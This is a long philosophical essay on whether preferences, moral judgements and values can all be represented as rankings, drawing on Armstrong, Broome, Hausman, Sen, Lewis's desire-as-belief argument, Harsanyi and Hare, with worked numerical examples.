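# Do values, preferences and moral judgements share one formal representation as rankings?

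## What does it mean to say that values, preferences and morals are all rankings?

The same person may prefer tea to coffee, judge that it would be wrong to break a promise, and value honesty. Economists have built much of their theory on preferences, which they describe with a ranking, a relation that holds between two items when one is at least as good as the other from some point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether rankings can also describe moral judgements and values, and about how much would follow if they could.

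In the post *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that values, preferences and morals are the same thing at the object level, where people evaluate things in the world, because all of them express that one state of the world or course of action is better than another. He grants that people distinguish them at the meta level, where people consider the status of their own evaluations. There they treat values and morals as fundamental, tied to identity and universalisable (fit to hold for everyone), and preferences as more personal and contingent.

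Armstrong leaves that distinction to meta-preferences, a person's preferences about her own preferences. In a later post, *“Moral” as a preference label*, he agrees that a taste for avocado or sausages should not rank as high as human rights. But he wants the extra weight to come from people's meta-preferences and not from a rule that a designer adds.

One reader commented on the 2018 post that morality and preference are clearly distinct concepts, and that people mostly use the words that way. The reader and Armstrong could both be right, because "the same thing" has several possible meanings.

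### Three claims in one sentence

The form claim is that a person's preferences, moral judgements and values can each be represented by a ranking of states or actions. The scale claim adds that all three fit into one common ranking, with one unit for trading them off, so that a certain amount of enjoyment makes up for a certain amount of wrongdoing. The attitude claim is that preferring something, judging it morally better and valuing it are one kind of mental state.

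Armstrong's words "the same thing" sound like the attitude claim, but the reason he gives for them supports only the form claim. The form claim can hold where the attitude claim fails, as it does for colours. The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, points out that a property that comes in degrees has a comparative, as redness has "redder than". He treats "better than" as one comparative among many, the comparative of goodness. A ranking of colours by redness shares much of its structure with a ranking by preference, but that doesn't make redness an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) likewise distinguishes preferences in the ordinary sense, which are comparative likings, from the use of a preference relation to express grades of any property with a suitable structure.

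This also makes the form claim rather weak, so some criticism of "preferences" doesn't apply to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the idea that AI systems should simply follow human preferences, and two of its complaints bear on Armstrong's sentence. The first is that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values, roughly what a word like "loyal" describes beyond approval. A defender of the form claim can accept this, since a ranking may be accurate and still leave out the reasons behind it. The second complaint does count against the scale claim, because it is that utility functions neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them.

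### The parts of a ranking

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". When the point of view is a person's preferences, the name for this relation is weak preference, and two further relations follow from it:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- Indifference, A ~ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of items, so that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any A and B, and incomplete otherwise. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C.

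Suppose Maria has a free evening and three ways to spend it. She can go to a concert, visit a sick friend in hospital, or stay at home. She would enjoy the concert most, and she would rather stay at home than sit in a hospital, so her ranking by preference is

concert ≻ home ≻ visit.

She also thinks that the visit would be morally better than either alternative, and that morally there is nothing to choose between the other two. Her moral ranking is

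visit ≻ concert ~ home.

Both rankings are complete and transitive. They order the same three items differently, but Maria doesn't contradict herself by holding both, because each ranks them from a different point of view. She is indifferent between the concert and staying at home in her moral ranking because she has compared them and judged them morally equal. If she couldn't compare them, that ranking would be incomplete.

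A ranking does not have to be complete, and an incomplete one is often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone choosing among five objects. If she knows which one she likes best, she does not need to rank the other four. Armstrong also allows for incomplete rankings, noting that preferences need not order everything they cover, unlike reward functions and utility functions.

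He also doesn't expect real people to have tidy rankings. In the same post he calls human values contradictory, as when respect for human rights conflicts with the wish to reduce harm, and underdefined, as when an opinion depends on whether the question mentions saving people or people dying. This is compatible with his point that each judgement has the form "this is better than that", because judgements of that form can still fail to make up a consistent ranking. Anyone who defends the claim that values, preferences and morals are all rankings should say whether they mean that each judgement is a comparison or that a person's judgements together form a consistent ranking.

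### Why "better" seems to behave the same way everywhere

The strongest simple argument for the form claim starts from the logic of the word "better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that people use "better" and "equal in value to" to express both their own wishes and betterness that matches no particular person's wishes. The two relations seem to have the same structural properties in both uses.

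Logicians usually count four such properties as part of the meaning of the terms, and Maria's evening illustrates them. If she prefers the concert to staying at home, she does not prefer staying at home to the concert. Likewise, if the visit is morally better than the concert, the concert is not morally better than the visit. If one option is level with another, in enjoyment or in morality, the second is also level with the first. Every option is level with itself, and no option is both better than another and level with it. None of these inferences depends on what Maria wants, so logicians call the whole subject "preference logic" even when they apply it to things nobody would ordinarily call preferences.

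Broome (1991) explains in the preface to *Weighing goods* that he took techniques from utility theory, which economists had developed for preferences, and applied them to the structure of good. He considers this project more general because it applies whether or not a person's preferences determine what is good for her. This is decent evidence for the form claim, at least for goodness, because a philosopher could apply the economists' algebra to a different subject.

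But this argument is about how "better" behaves, so it applies directly only to judgements that already contain a comparative. Many moral judgements, such as "you ought to visit her", "lying is wrong" and "you may stay at home if you like", have no explicit comparative. Someone still has to show that these can be restated as comparisons without loss of meaning.

The four properties also do not imply transitivity, which is more controversial. Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". Larry Temkin doubts that meaning or logic guarantees it, according to a review of his book *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If Temkin is right, preference and betterness might still share a formal structure, but a looser one than economists usually assume.

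### What the numbers mean

A utility function assigns numbers to items so that higher-ranked items get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents as unsurprising. One lines up the options from worst to best, lets ties share a place, and numbers the places. (With infinitely many options the two conditions are not enough. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, in which any difference in one respect, however small, outweighs every difference in another.)

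The numbers for Maria's preferences could be 3 for the concert, 2 for home and 1 for the visit, or equally well 100, 2 and 1. Both assignments record the same ranking, and the 100 does not mean that she likes the concert fifty times as much as an evening at home. Numbers like these are called ordinal utilities because only their order carries information.

Averaging ordinal utilities is therefore meaningless, which matters as soon as choices involve risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives an example. An even chance of two options numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of two options numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks above the first.

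Interval utilities carry more. They also record how large the gaps between options are, relative to one another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure the gaps with lotteries. Offer Maria a choice between a certain evening at home and a ticket that sends her to the concert with probability p and to the hospital otherwise, and look for the p at which she is indifferent. Say it is 3/4. Give the visit a utility of 0 and the concert a utility of 1. Then the utility of staying at home is

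3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4,

so home lies three quarters of the way up from the visit to the concert. Had she been indifferent at p = 1/10, home would have been only slightly better than the hospital, with the concert far above both.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, each new number is the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1, so home gets 4. Any such change of zero point and unit is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

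Interval utilities require more of a ranking than ordinal ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive, and also to satisfy independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who would refuse any chance of committing a grave wrong, however tiny, for a modest gain violates continuity. She still has a ranking, but expected utility cannot represent it.

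The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory replies to a similar case by pointing out that many people deny they would risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. It is less clear whether this reply also applies to risks of wrongdoing, since people may think of them quite differently from risks of death.

These facts about numbers show how the form claim can hold without the scale claim. Suppose Maria's moral ranking assigns 2 to the visit and 1 each to the concert and home. Even if we generously treat these numbers and her preference numbers 3, 2, 1 as interval utilities, adding them for an overall verdict would also require a common unit.

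| Evening | Preference | Moral | Sum | Moral, times ten | New sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concert | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| Home | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |

With the original numbers, the concert comes out ahead. Multiplying the moral numbers by ten only changes their unit and leaves Maria's moral ranking the same, but it puts the visit well ahead. The two rankings don't determine how many units of moral betterness offset one unit of preference. To establish the scale claim, someone has to supply that ratio and defend it.

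Decision theorists know this difficulty from comparisons between people. Two people may rank three holiday destinations identically and be indifferent at the same odds, even though one thinks the top choice is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad. Maria's case is perhaps more hopeful, because she is one person who has to decide what to do tonight, and we might be able to infer a rate from her decisions. But that rate would be a further fact about her that the two rankings don't contain.

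### Ranking states and ranking actions

Armstrong's sentence mentions "a certain state of the world or a certain course of action" without distinguishing the two. A ranking of states, which orders ways the world could turn out, may differ from a ranking of actions, which orders things that someone could do.

Decision theorists have treated the relation between them in different ways. Leonard Savage, in 1954, kept them separate. In his theory a person's basic desires concern outcomes, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each condition the world might be in. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for instance, yields a very comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The utility of the act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each condition is. (Savage reserves the word "state" for conditions such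 as rain, which the person cannot control. What Armstrong calls a state of the world is closer to Savage's outcomes.)

In 1965, Richard Jeffrey put everything into a single ordering of propositions. The ordering includes both "It rains on Saturday" and "I go for a stroll on Saturday", and an act is a proposition that the person can make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out the uncomfortable consequence that a person seems to assess her own acts from the outside, much as she would the weather.

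For many everyday preferences, it hardly matters whether one ranks actions or the states they lead to, but the difference matters more for moral judgements. Suppose Maria has promised to visit her friend, and then learns that the friend's sister will be there all evening and will be equally good company. If one describes states only by how well everyone fares, going to the concert now leads to the better state, because the friend is no worse off and Maria has more fun. Many people would still rank keeping the promise above breaking it, and this ranking of actions does not follow from that ranking of states.

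Someone who wants to rank only states can answer that a world containing a broken promise is a different and worse state, and that the description should have included the broken promise. This answer works in Maria's case. It leaves open whether the same approach works for moral rules in general, and whether a ranking of states still explains anything once the states include every fact about who did what.

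A ranking of states may leave open what a person has to do, even if everybody accepts the ranking. Broome writes that betterness affects what one ought to do but often does not fully determine it. Maria could agree that the world would be better if she went to the hospital and still ask whether she is obliged to go.

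## Is a preference a judgement that one thing is better than another?

Maria's preference ranking put the concert first and the hospital visit last, while her moral ranking put the visit first. This description treats morality as outside her preferences. People often talk that way, but they also use "prefer" for the verdict a person reaches after considering everything, including morality. The attitude claim looks more plausible on the second use than on the first.

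The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses of the word "preference". When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys the beef more. When a politician such as Margaret Thatcher prefers one policy to another, she judges it superior, whatever she enjoys. The "racial preferences" of affirmative action are better chances, which involve neither liking nor judging. And a waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad is only asking which one she chooses.

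Thatcher's kind of preference, which Hausman calls a comparative evaluation, comes closest to Armstrong's formula "this is better than that". The comparison may be in one respect or overall. Thatcher might object on ideological grounds to the state providing health care but favour strengthening the National Health Service for political reasons. Each of these is a single-aspect preference, which compares options in one respect with other things equal. To form a total preference, which takes into account everything she thinks relevant, she has to resolve the conflict between them. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total preferences.

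### From five assumptions to one ranking

Hausman's argument starts from how economists use preferences to explain and predict choices. He thinks they rely on five assumptions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which economists typically list as axioms. They usually leave the other three unstated:

- Context independence: whether a person prefers A to B does not vary with the setting or with what else is on offer.
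- Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- Choice determination: she never chooses an alternative when she knows of an available one that she prefers.

Nobody satisfies all five, and Hausman regards them as idealisations that do little harm in some settings, such as when a buyer chooses from a short list of cars. But preferences have to be the sort of thing that *could* satisfy them, so they must be comparative, unlike wants, since a person can want two incompatible things without ranking them. They must also be subjective, meaning that they rank alternatives as the person understands them.

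Choice determination makes preferences total. Suppose Maria's preferences left out her moral views. She would then most prefer the concert, and she knows that she could go. If she visits the hospital out of duty, she has knowingly passed up an available option that she prefers, which choice determination excludes. The same problem would arise with anything else that affected her choice but was left out of her preferences. So if beliefs, preferences and constraints together are to fix her choice, her moral commitments have to affect it through her preferences. On this account, if Maria goes to the hospital, she prefers to go, and the ranking concert ≻ home ≻ visit records only a single-aspect preference, roughly what she would enjoy.

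Her moral judgement is one of the things that contribute to her total preference, but that does not make it a preference. A factor in a preference can be a different kind of thing from the preference. Fuel consumption, for example, affects which car she would rather buy, but it is not an attitude.

Context independence also constrains what people rank. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and how likely the second scoop is to drip on his suit. So he has no context-independent preference between one scoop and two. Hausman concludes that the items ranked must be complete states of the world, such as two states that differ only in how many scoops Jack eats. This is another idealisation, because nobody has compared many such states.

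### Does a preference have to be a judgement at all?

Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists don't use this concept of preference and shouldn't. He reads Hausman as committed to the theory that people form preferences by combining a great many single-aspect evaluations into one verdict. Angner thinks cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted that theory. He adds that the leading post-war economists treated preferences as primitive and refused to explain where they came from. More generally, he objects that preferences in economics don't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants.

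Hausman has since conceded that some of his wording invited this reading, but he rejects it. He agrees that people can't do the calculation needed to rank everything completely and transitively, but says economists don't need a theory of how they could. By "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choice. By "total" he means that everything that affects choice, other than beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking. A total preference may rest on a whim, or disappear as soon as the person thinks it over. He thinks the post-war economists misdescribed their own practice.

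This seems a good answer to Angner, but it weakens the link between preferring something and judging it better. Someone who takes the left-hand path on a whim has a total preference for it in Hausman's sense. It would be odd to say she thinks it is better.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma goes further and denies that preferences in decision theory are mental attitudes of any kind. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her preferences context-independent, a decision theorist has to distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting, and so on for every circumstance that might matter. Thoma argues that people's everyday likings are for coffee and tea, not for these finely described alternatives. She concludes that a preference in decision theory is simply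 a choice that a person makes or would make.

Hausman replies that choices are no more finely described than likings. An observer sees only that Thoma chooses coffee one day and tea the next, and even one with months of records will be surprised when she asks for tea because she has a sore throat. Context independence is an idealisation on either view.

Hausman also argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio, but eats at Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. Thoma can say that the two men chose from different menus, since Tony's menu contained only what he thought was available. But then nobody can tell from their behaviour alone what either of them chose.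 Hypothetical choices don't help, according to Hausman, because a disposition to choose toast if one believed that toast and bran flakes were on offer is already a mental state. People also have preferences about things they don't get to choose, such as who wins an election, and their votes would be hard to predict without those preferences.

He does accept Guala's point that committees and animals can have preferences, with different causes from human ones, so he now offers his mental account only for humans. This matters for the attitude claim because, if a committee can prefer one candidate to another without any mind judging her better, then preferring as such does not consist in judging.

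### Acting against one's interest and against one's judgement

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), complained that economists use "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes her better off, and so cannot describe people who knowingly choose what is worse for themselves. He called the motive for such choices commitment and distinguished it from sympathy. Someone who tries to stop torture because the thought of it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy, since the victims' suffering lowers her own welfare, whereas someone who feels no worse but believes torture is wrong and is ready to act against it is moved by commitment. Maria acts from commitment if she visits her friend even though she expects a worse evening than she could have had.

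Hausman answers that Sen confuses preference with expected advantage. Someone may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her interests, or even that a Democratic Senate would suit her better. If preferences are total, commitments help shape them, so Maria acts against her interest but not against her preference.

This dispute is partly about words. Sen and Hausman both accept that people sometimes sacrifice their own interests for moral reasons, and Hausman's terminology allows him to say so. But we can't tell from Maria's total preference alone whether she went to the hospital because she is fond of her friend or because she thought she ought to. Sen wanted a theory with enough structure to show the difference, and proposed that people also rank their possible rankings. The economist John Harsanyi likewise gave each person a separate set of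 ethical preferences. So Sen's cases don't undermine the idea of a total preference, but they do count against any view on which it fully describes what someone cares about.

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished what a person desires from what she values. A squash player who is losing badly may strongly desire to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, without thinking that there is anything to be said for it. Watson therefore separated what moves a person to act from what leads her to judge which action would be best. The two agree in a free agent, but they can differ.

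Preferring something and judging it better differ most clearly in weakness of will. Suppose a smoker judges that it would be better, all things considered, to refuse a cigarette, but accepts it anyway. He knows he could refuse, and nobody is forcing him. If preferences determine choices, he prefers to smoke even though he judges that refusing would be better. If instead his preference is whatever he judges best, he prefers to refuse, and his preference has failed to determine his choice. Hausman leaves some room for the second description, since he allows that total rankings may fail to determine choice where there is a "blunder in execution". But it is hard to see a blunder in the smoker's act, since he carries it out competently.

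Both could hold if the smoker changes his mind at the last moment and thinks, while lighting up, that smoking is better. This surely happens, but it is a less convincing account of the smoker who says "I really shouldn't" with the cigarette already in his hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences mentions a related case, the addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. His meta-preference conflicts with his preference, but he need not be weak-willed in Watson's sense, because wanting to have different desires is not the same as judging which action is best.

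### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

These cases all involve people who are failing in some way. A defender of the attitude claim could therefore limit it to perfectly rational people, who want things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued that even this is impossible, first in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and then in a 1996 sequel.

Lewis was defending a view that philosophers associate with David Hume, that only desires move us and beliefs just guide us towards what we desire. His imagined opponent describes a university department choosing between two candidates. One member votes for a disagreeable candidate because she believes that hiring him would be good, though she has no desire to have him as a colleague. A belief about what is good seems to have moved her by itself. Lewis could reply that she must also have desired to do what is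 good. The opponent then says that in such cases the belief and the desire necessarily go together, and Lewis tested this claim.

He used Richard Jeffrey's theory of propositions, known as evidential decision theory. A rational person has a credence P(A) in each proposition A, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident she is that it is true. She also assigns it a desirability V(A), roughly how welcome the news would be that A is true. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the different ways in which things might be, exactly one of which is actual, then

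V(A) = V(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + V(A and S₂) × P(S₂ given A) + …

Let A be the proposition that Maria's sick friend has had an operation. Maria thinks an operation has a 3/4 chance of curing her friend and otherwise does nothing. A cure is worth 8 to her and no change is worth 0, so V(A) = 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 0 = 6. The theory is called evidential because the weights, here 3/4 and 1/4, depend on what the truth of A would indicate about everything else.

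The argument uses desirabilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, like probabilities. A° stands for the proposition that A is good. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) reconstructs the simpler, 1996 version of Lewis's proof as follows.

1. Desire-as-Belief: V(A) = P(A°). A rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good.
2. Invariance: learning that A is true leaves the desirability of A as it was.
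3. Desire-as-Belief must still hold after she learns A. Her credence in A° is then P(A° given A), so this is also the desirability of A at that point.
4. By Invariance, the desirability of A is the same before and after. Hence P(A°) = P(A° given A).

The last line means that A and A° are probabilistically independent, so Maria learns nothing about whether the operation is a good thing by finding out whether the friend has had it. That could be true at a particular moment, but Lewis argues that it can't stay true as she goes on learning things in the ordinary way.

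Suppose Maria has no idea either way, so she divides her credence equally among the four possibilities. A nurse she trusts then tells her, "Either your friend has had the operation, or they have missed the chance to do something good." This amounts to "A or A°". It rules out only the fourth possibility, so Maria now divides her credence equally among the other three.

| Possibility | Before | After the nurse's remark |
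| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Operation, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No operation, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No operation, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, Maria's credence that the operation is good is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Her credence that it is good given that it has happened is the same, since 1/4 divided by 1/2 is 1/2. After the remark, her credence that the operation is good is 2/3, but her credence that it is good given that it has happened is still 1/2, since 1/3 divided by 2/3 is 1/2. According to Desire-as-Belief, she should now desire the operation to degree 2/3, but to degree 1/2 once she learns that it has happened. According to Invariance, these two degrees should be the same.

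The numbers can differ by much more. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, consider someone who learns that A and A° are not both true. If Maria learned this instead, the first row of the table would drop to 0. Her credence that the operation is good would be 1/3, but her credence that it is good given that it has happened would be 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that it therefore doesn't help to say that desire only approximately matches belief, or is only proportional to it.

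Maria could avoid the contradiction by refusing to revise her credences in the usual way, which is to rule out the possibilities the evidence excludes and keep her credences in the rest in the same proportions. Lewis thought giving up this rule would be far worse than giving up Desire-as-Belief, and few people would disagree.

### Which premise to give up

Invariance looks like the weakest premise if desirability is treated as the value of news. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (Stefánsson 2014) criticises it, and Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it contradicts the theory Lewis was using. A proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", is no news to anyone, and Jeffrey's theory fixes its desirability at 0. When a person becomes certain of A, hearing that A is true is no news to her either, so its desirability must also become 0.

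Suppose that surviving the day is 10 units better than not surviving. If someone has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the news that she will survive has a desirability of 5, and the news that she won't has a desirability of −5. At a 90 per cent chance, the figures are 1 and −9. When she is sure to survive, they are 0 and −10. The desirability of surviving falls from 5 to 0 as she grows more confident, but she still ranks surviving 10 units above dying.

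Lewis argued for Invariance by claiming that if a possibility is described fully enough to include what is good in it, a person's own opinions about goodness no longer affect how she values it. His example was a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly. He said that this would be a good thing on its own terms, and that his belief that pain is not good affects only how likely he thinks such a world is. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that for this argument to work, the description would have to include a claim about its own goodness. They see no reason why someone who believes that there are facts about what is good must accept such self-referential propositions.

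Bradley and List show that Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both be kept if one restricts what people learn. They treat a possible world as a pair, consisting of all the ordinary facts and all the evaluative facts, and assume that a person's credences about the two are independent. If Maria hears that the surgeon has arrived, her credence in the operation may rise from 1/2 to 3/4. The four cells become 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and her credence that the operation is good is 1/2 with or without the assumption that it has happened. The nurse's remark breaks the independence because it mixes an ordinary fact with an evaluative one. Bradley and List reply that someone who learns a mixed proposition should expect her evaluations to change, and so has no reason to insist on Invariance. They therefore deny that the premises all hold together in any one case. (They concede that it may not always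 be possible to separate the two kinds of fact.)

Lewis's proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after Maria changes her mind. Hájek and Pettit object that on some theories of ethics it doesn't. If "the operation is good" means "I approve of the operation", then it means one thing when Maria says it and another when the surgeon does, and its meaning may shift as her attitudes do. The proposition that her desire has to match can then change too, so the proof fails. They think that "right" may work in a similar way, because on many theories the right act is the one that does best by the agent's own expectations, so which act is right depends on her credences.

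Lewis anticipated this response and called it too easy, since for any degree of desire one can find some proposition that the person believes to that degree. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy defence can still succeed. The more serious worry is that if Maria's "it's good" and the surgeon's "it isn't" report only their own attitudes, the two statements don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that Maria and the surgeon could still have something to argue about if both assume that people with the same information and sound reasoning would approve of the same things. That is a large assumption to make about moral disagreement in general.

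*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) gives the most unusual reply, because it grants Invariance for the sake of argument. Campbell objects to the table, which treats the operation and its goodness as two separate matters. He tries to prove that anyone who accepts Desire-as-Belief must take her credence in "A is good" to be her credence that something good is the case, given A. Her credence in A° would then already be conditional on A, so learning A could not change it. Campbell acknowledges a difficulty: Lewis had argued earlier that no proposition can systematically match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell regards that argument as controversial, but his own defence works only if it fails.

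#### A simpler reason to reject Desire-as-Belief

These replies all try to block Lewis's proof, but there is a better reason to give up the simple form of Desire-as-Belief, and it does not involve Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a sailing trip on which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. Anyone would be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good. Most people would also find saving both about twice as desirable, meaning that they would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. According to Desire-as-Belief, their credence that saving both would be good should then be about twice their credence that saving Ann would be good. This is impossible, because their credence that saving Ann would be good is already close to 1 and no credence can exceed 1.

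If six friends are in the water and someone finds saving all of them six times as desirable as saving one, the thesis implies that their confidence that it is good to save any particular friend can be at most one in six. Switching to causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by what an act would bring about, does not remove the problem. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues on separate grounds that this switch is not an easy way to rescue the thesis.

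The mistake is to measure how good something is by how sure one is that it is good at all. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already replied to Lewis by rejecting Desire-as-Belief itself and proposing instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. If Maria thinks the operation is equally likely to do 10 units of good or none, she should desire it to degree 5. Broome held that Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this proposal, because they disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

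Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that even this version is compatible with three further reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson notice that it also seems to bring Invariance back, because learning A does not change how much good one expects given A. They solve this by letting the boundaries between levels of goodness move as the person learns. In the survival example, the world in which she lives counts as good to degree 5 when her chances are even and to degree 0 once she is certain to live, but it always ranks above the world in which she dies.

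### Where this leaves the attitude claim

Lewis's proof is weaker evidence against the attitude claim than it may appear. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that Desire-as-Belief is a thesis about what rationality requires. Someone could accept it and still hold that beliefs and desires are different states, which rational people keep consistent with each other. If the thesis is false, desiring something is not the same as being confident that it is good, but it could still be the same as expecting good from it. Campbell discusses one view of this kind, on which all rational people desire things in proportion to their credence that something objectively good will result. Lewis called this view unproblematic and did not try to refute it.

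The smoker is a bigger problem for the attitude claim than Lewis's proof. He may expect more good from refusing the cigarette and still take it. Calling him irrational doesn't solve the problem, because if preferring something and judging it better were the same state, even an irrational person couldn't have one without the other. A defender can still reserve the word "preference" for a person's considered judgement of what is best, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. But preferences in that sense don't determine what the smoker does, and economists would need another word for whatever does.

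None of this damages the form claim. To say that the smoker is weak-willed is to say that he ranks refusing above smoking in his judgement and below it in what moves him, so the description already involves two rankings. Lewis's proof, for its part, begins by giving each rational person a function V that orders propositions by how much she desires them, and a proof that starts from such an ordering can't show that desires lack one. What it rules out is a particular link between that ordering and her beliefs. (This isn't only because Lewis worked with exact numbers. John Collins proved a similar result in 1988 for a version of the thesis without them.)

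The case of Ann and Bob even counts slightly in favour of the form claim. Desire-as-Belief failed there because its only evaluative judgement was "A is good", which is either true or false and contains no comparison. A description of what people think about the two friends in the water has to include the judgement that saving both is better than saving one.

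## Are moral judgements a kind of preference?

The smoker example shows that someone can prefer a thing without judging it better. Moral judgements might still all be a special sort of preference. Maria's judgement that she ought to visit her friend would then be the same kind of attitude as her liking for concerts, with an added feature that makes it moral. Harsanyi and the philosophers R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn each proposed a different feature.

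### Choosing as if one could be anyone

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) separates a person's subjective preferences, which guide her ordinary choices, from her ethical preferences, which are impartial. She forms her ethical preferences by comparing social arrangements as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. She has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances, so a music lover who imagines being tone-deaf must value concerts as a tone-deaf person does.

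Suppose Maria's town can afford either a bigger concert hall or an evening bus to the hospital, and the choice affects only Maria and her neighbour Joseph, who needs regular treatment. The numbers below are interval utilities, and we assume for now that one unit means the same for both people.

| Policy | Maria | Joseph | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concert hall | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Hospital bus | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

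Maria prefers the hall for herself, by 8 to 5. If she had an even chance of being either person, the hall would be a gamble worth 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 1 = 4.5 and the bus would be worth 5.5, so her ethical ranking puts the bus first. In a passage reproduced in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi argues that taking the mean needs no further ethical postulate, because anyone whose impersonal preferences are rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense must rank arrangements this way, given the equal chances.

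The ranking depends on the common unit. If Joseph's unit is worth half of Maria's, the means become 4.25 for the hall and 4 for the bus, and the order reverses. Harsanyi thought the weights on different people's utilities could have an objective basis if we knew enough about those people, and would otherwise depend on value judgements.

The mean also does not reflect distribution. A third policy worth 10 to Maria and 1 to Joseph would tie with the bus, and someone might object to it because it leaves Joseph so far behind. That objection is surely a moral judgement, whether or not it is correct. So Harsanyi seems to have described the moral judgements of a utilitarian rather than moral judgements in general.

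His theory fits the form claim very well, since it produces an explicit ranking with numbers. It supports the scale claim less, because the common unit applies across Maria and Joseph but not across Maria's own two rankings. It also gives little support to the attitude claim, because an ethical preference is what Maria would prefer in an imaginary situation, and she could calculate the averages correctly without feeling any inclination to support the bus.

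### Hare's universal prescriptions

Hare started from the meaning of "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that to assent sincerely to "Maria ought to visit her friend" is to have an overriding desire that she visit. The judgement must also be universal, so it can't depend on who in particular is involved. Anyone who makes it must accept the same judgement about every situation of exactly the same kind, including those in which they are in somebody else's position.

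Hare illustrated this in 1963 with a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can say "I will put A in prison" without committing himself to anything else, but if he says "I ought to put A in prison", he accepts a principle under which C should do the same to him. He probably can't bring himself to want that. Hare thought the argument works even if B has no debts, because B must still accept that the principle would apply to him if he were in A's position.

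A fanatic who thinks that debtors deserve to suffer can escape the argument, because he is willing to go to prison himself. Hare at first accepted this. He later argued that a moral ideal is in practice just a universal preference, whose weight depends on how many people's preferences it would satisfy and how strong those preferences are. On this view, a fanatic who lets his ideal outweigh the stronger preferences of others is a kind of egoist. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) concludes that anyone who thinks this through will make the same judgements as a utilitarian. He therefore ends up close to Harsanyi, though he starts from the logic of a word rather than from an imaginary lottery.

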